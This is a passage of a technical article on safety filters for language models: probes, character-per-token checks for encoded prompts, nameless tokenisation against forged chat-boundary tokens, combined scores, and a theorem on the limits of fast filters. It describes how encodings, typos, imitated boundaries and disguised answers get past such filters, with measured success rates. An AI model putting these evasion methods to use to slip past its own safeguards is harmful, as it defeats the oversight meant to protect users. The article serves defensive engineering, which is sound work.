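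People paid to attack the final system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. One finding is too few for a firm comparison, because it is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the earlier design's rate of 0.019. The main results also don't separate formatting changes from other kinds of attack.

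### Can formatting mislead a probe?

Formatting can still affect a probe that shares the model's tokeniser. In the typing-error experiment described earlier, a few errors per message cut a probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points. David and colleagues traced the drop to the probe reading only the last token of the message, which several of the errors were close to. A typing error changes the activations sharply at the affected token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The researchers measured this with errors that left the number of tokens unchanged, so the change can't simply come from a word breaking into more pieces.

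Probes that used more of the message were more robust to formatting changes. The table shows the change in detection rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | Errors mostly near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, plain average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
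| All tokens, weighted by learned importance | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, highest scores | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A plain average works well when a few tokens are damaged but badly when half the words are, because it gives the damaged tokens full weight.

A developer who wants to keep a single reading point can move it past the end of the user's message. The application adds about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message, reads the activations at the end of that text, and discards the text before the model answers. With this change, the same errors near the end lowered detection only from 99.3% to 98.7%. Training the original probe on misspelled messages was less effective, at 93.8%. This text added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request.

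Unfamiliar data is a bigger problem than typing errors. When David and colleagues tested the probe on datasets left out of its training, it caught 38.9% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 47.2% with the added text. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) found that the wording of that text matters. Asking the model to classify the message raised the AUC by up to about 4 points on unfamiliar datasets, and the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin also cite earlier research in which probes with over 98% accuracy had learned trigger words and did not generalise.

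A probe's verdict may also depend on the language of the input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examined the activations associated with a model's role as an assistant. These activations were less similar to the English ones in languages whose text the tokeniser splits into more pieces, although a language's share of web text explained part of this. The study didn't test safety probes, but its findings are a reason to test a probe separately in each language.

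The practical obstacle to using a probe is access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an online service normally receives only text, so it can't use a probe unless the provider offers one. A probe is also trained on one model's activations, so it has to be retrained when the target model changes.

### Counting characters per token

Because tokenisers break unusual text into more, shorter tokens, a filter can also treat such a division as a warning. *Broken-Token* uses this to detect encoded prompts. It divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens:

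$$\text{CPT} = \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{tokens}}$$

The sentence "Please bring the form tomorrow" has 30 characters, or 6 per token if each word is one token. Written backwards, it might take 14 tokens, or about 2.1 characters each. In a real example from the paper, GPT-4o's tokeniser split a 613-character passage from a famous speech into 128 tokens (4.8 characters each). After a simple letter substitution, the passage produced 294 tokens (2.1 each). The best threshold for this tokeniser was 2.92, so the rule would flag only the second version.

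The test used about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. With four tokenisers, thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 separated ordinary from encoded prompts with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy. The count needs no extra model and takes almost no time.

These accuracies make false alarms look rarer than they are, because five out of six test prompts were encoded. The paper also gives results for each encoding separately, with equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts. For GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% on four very different encodings. The identical results suggest that the errors were the same each time, namely ordinary prompts that the rule wrongly flagged. If so, the rule flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. The same calculation gives 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy,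 so accuracy might be somewhat lower on new prompts.

Accuracy fell sharply for Chinese and Arabic, so *Broken-Token* proposes a second check with the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English. This tokeniser often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character. The decoded tokens therefore contain more characters in total than the original text, which shows that the text isn't in the Latin alphabet. The check avoids false alarms on ordinary Chinese, but the researchers didn't test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

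Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also cause false alarms. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of seven tokenisers, reports 1.3 tokens per word for English with a recent tokeniser and between 2.2 and 3.7 for Czech and Polish. At 3.7 tokens per word, a text must average more than ten characters per word, counting the space, to stay above a threshold of 2.8 characters per token, and few ordinary texts do. At 2.2 tokens per word, it must average just over six, which ordinary Polish may only narrowly exceed.

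No false positive rate is available for program code, which contains many short symbols and invented names. Results probably depend on the tokeniser, because *Tokka-Bench* found that GPT-2's fits 29% to 51% less code into each token than newer ones. Serial numbers, web addresses and passwords may look like encoded text too. To find an encoded passage inside a normal prompt, *Broken-Token* suggests applying the rule to a moving window of, for example, five tokens. An email of 1,000 tokens has 996 such windows, and a single order number could trigger the rule.

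The rule also misses small changes. If one misspelled word added two tokens to the passage above, the average would fall only from 4.8 to 4.7. Plainly worded attacks don't lower the average at all. A low average is therefore a better reason to send a prompt to a slower check than to block it. The developer should set the threshold using ordinary prompts in each language the product supports, with code as a separate category.

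### Guarantees instead of lists of tricks

A developer can guarantee some properties of a filter for every possible text. Prompt Guard 2 deletes all spaces, so changing the spacing cannot alter its score. Splitting text into overlapping windows guarantees that a short passage appears whole in at least one of them. A rule for encoded text, however, will always depend on which encodings the developer thought to test.

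*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for message boundaries. Chat software joins the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool results into one sequence, with reserved tokens marking where each part begins and ends. Each reserved token has a written form, which the makers of open models publish. An ordinary tokeniser converts that written form into the reserved token wherever it occurs, even inside a user's message. A user can therefore create a boundary that the model can't distinguish from a real one.

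Nameless tokenisation uses two separate routes. The program that assembles the prompt inserts the reserved tokens directly as numbers. A second copy of the tokeniser, which has no written form for them, processes all other text. If $E(t)$ is the set of tokens that this copy produces from a text $t$, and $C$ is the set of reserved tokens, then

$$E(t) \cap C = \varnothing \quad \text{for every text } t$$

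The two sets never overlap, whatever anyone types, so the developer doesn't need a list of forbidden strings.

Yang and colleagues examined 256 tokenisers of popular open chat models and found that user text could produce a reserved token in every one. Software libraries offer a setting to prevent this, but 56.6% of the tokenisers remained vulnerable with it switched on. The setting covers only tokens that the model's makers have labelled as special, and many had not labelled the tokens that mark tool calls. In a further test of 16,415 variations of reserved tokens' written forms, 27.3% produced a reserved token without any defence, 5.1% with the setting, and none with nameless tokenisation.

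Filters that search for the written forms also stopped all 16,415, but they damaged the text. This matters when, for example, a programmer asks a chatbot to explain a log file from chat software. Models correctly answered 59.9% of questions about text containing the markers with nameless tokenisation, and between 2.2% and 24.1% when a filter had deleted or replaced the markers. On ordinary tasks, accuracy was almost unchanged (88.9% against 89.1% without a defence).

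The guarantee covers only message boundaries, so a harmful request in plain language passes through unchanged. Models also respond to text that merely looks like a boundary, so attacks that imitated a new user message still succeeded 92.8% of the time with the method, down from 99.9% without it. The success rate of attacks that imitated the developer's instructions rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. The method helped more when the real instructions told the model to treat the user's text as data. In that case, it reduced the success rate of imitated user messages from 98.3% to 50.0% with Llama 3.1.

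Filters that are chat models, such as Llama Guard, also use reserved tokens. They probably need the same protection, because a false boundary could otherwise separate the text being checked from the filter's instructions.

### Combining several readings of one text

A filter can score the same prompt more than once, for example as typed, after the cleaning described earlier, and with a second tokeniser. A formatting change that distorts one score may not affect the others. The developer then needs a rule for choosing the verdict when the scores disagree.

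Suppose each of three readings wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and misses 20% of harmful ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Block the prompt if | Harmless blocked | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single reading flags it | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the three flags it | 2.97% | 0.8% |
| At least two flag it | 0.03% | 10.4% |
| All three flag it | 0.0001% | 48.8% |

Blocking on any alarm almost triples the false alarms. The developer could raise the threshold to compensate, as with several windows, but each reading would then miss more attacks. Requiring two alarms nearly eliminates false alarms in this example, but an attacker then has to evade only two of the three readings instead of all three.

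In practice, errors aren't independent. If one classifier scores three similar copies of an input, it may make the same mistake each time, and the extra computation achieves nothing. Combining scores from different kinds of model helps more. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks. They chose the best weights on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

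Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how much the combining rule matters. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on harmless and harmful prompts of up to about a million tokens, made up mostly of ordinary program code.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
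|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The first two rows use the same simple type of probe. Averaging its scores misses almost every attack because of dilution, while using the highest score blocks more than one in eight harmless prompts. The third probe learns which tokens to weigh more heavily and makes far fewer errors of both kinds, though it was trained only on shorter prompts. It still missed 42% of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

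A filter can send a suspicious prompt to a second model instead of blocking it immediately. Kramár and colleagues' system allows prompts that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a large language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the first filter or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of checking every prompt with Flash. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

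The same approach would suit formatting. If a prompt scores 0.2 as typed and 0.7 after cleaning, the difference is a reason to examine the prompt more closely. None of these studies tested this.

### A theoretical limit on fast filters

Any filter that does much less computation than the target model may be bound to miss some harmful prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long series of steps to solve.

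The puzzle they use starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

$$f(n, r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

If $n = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 5$, repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The person who made the puzzle knows that 33 is 3 × 11, so they can take a shortcut and replace the exponent $2^5 = 32$ with its remainder after division by $(3-1) \times (11-1) = 20$, which is 12. $2^{12}$ also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves nothing with numbers this small. But if $t$ is a billion and $n$ is too large to factorise, the maker needs comparatively few steps and everyone else needs a billion, one after another.

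In the proof, solving such a puzzle reveals a harmful instruction hidden in a prompt that looks innocent. The target model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model does not, so no such filter can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
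- The filter is significantly faster than the target model.
- The filter's developer can query the model in training, but the filter has no full access to the model's internals when it runs.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to conceal the puzzle.

The proof by Ball and colleagues also shows only that filtering fails for *some* model. They construct that model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. But they argue that apparently artificial weaknesses have mattered before, and cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that cost more than 60 million dollars.

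The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a small external filter can make any model safe. It doesn't show that current chatbots behave in the way it describes, and it gives no miss rate for any real filter. It also doesn't concern formatting, so it doesn't justify an ordinary engineering fault such as a filter failing on an extra space.

The theorem doesn't cover probes, because they use the target model's internals. A probe can use little compute itself and still benefit from the long computation the model has already done. That is a reason to try probes, but the proof doesn't establish that a probe would recognise the harmful instruction.

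Filters that check the answer instead of the prompt can also fail. In a second theorem, Ball and colleagues show that this is true even of an output filter with more computing power than the model. This requires answers whose harm nobody can judge efficiently, such as a complex business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. An output check can do much more against recognisably dangerous answers.

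### Limiting the damage of a miss

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which paired an input filter with an output filter that checked the answer as the model wrote it. An output filter helps against formatting changes because the answer is usually spelled normally even when the prompt isn't, as with the mistyped question about France.

An attacker can, however, ask for a disguised answer, and some disguises make sense only when read with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with one that judges the prompt and answer together. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the earlier rate, but the filter needed 50% more computation, so the researchers later added the probe. Disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two that got past the earlier filters cut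 Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.

For an agent, the check has to run before each action, because by the final answer the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. Restricting the agent's permissions gives stronger protection, since it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. If an assistant that summarises email has no permission to send any, a planted instruction to forward a message fails however the attacker formatted it. The application has to enforce the restriction outside the language model, because an attack might override an instruction in the prompt.

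Restricting an assistant's permissions makes it less useful. If it can't send email, for example, it can't answer routine messages. A compromise is to let it draft replies for the user to approve, though people who approve dozens of drafts a day may stop reading them. Even a chatbot with no tools can still explain something dangerous, and for that risk the developer has to rely on the input filter, the output check and the target model's own safety training.
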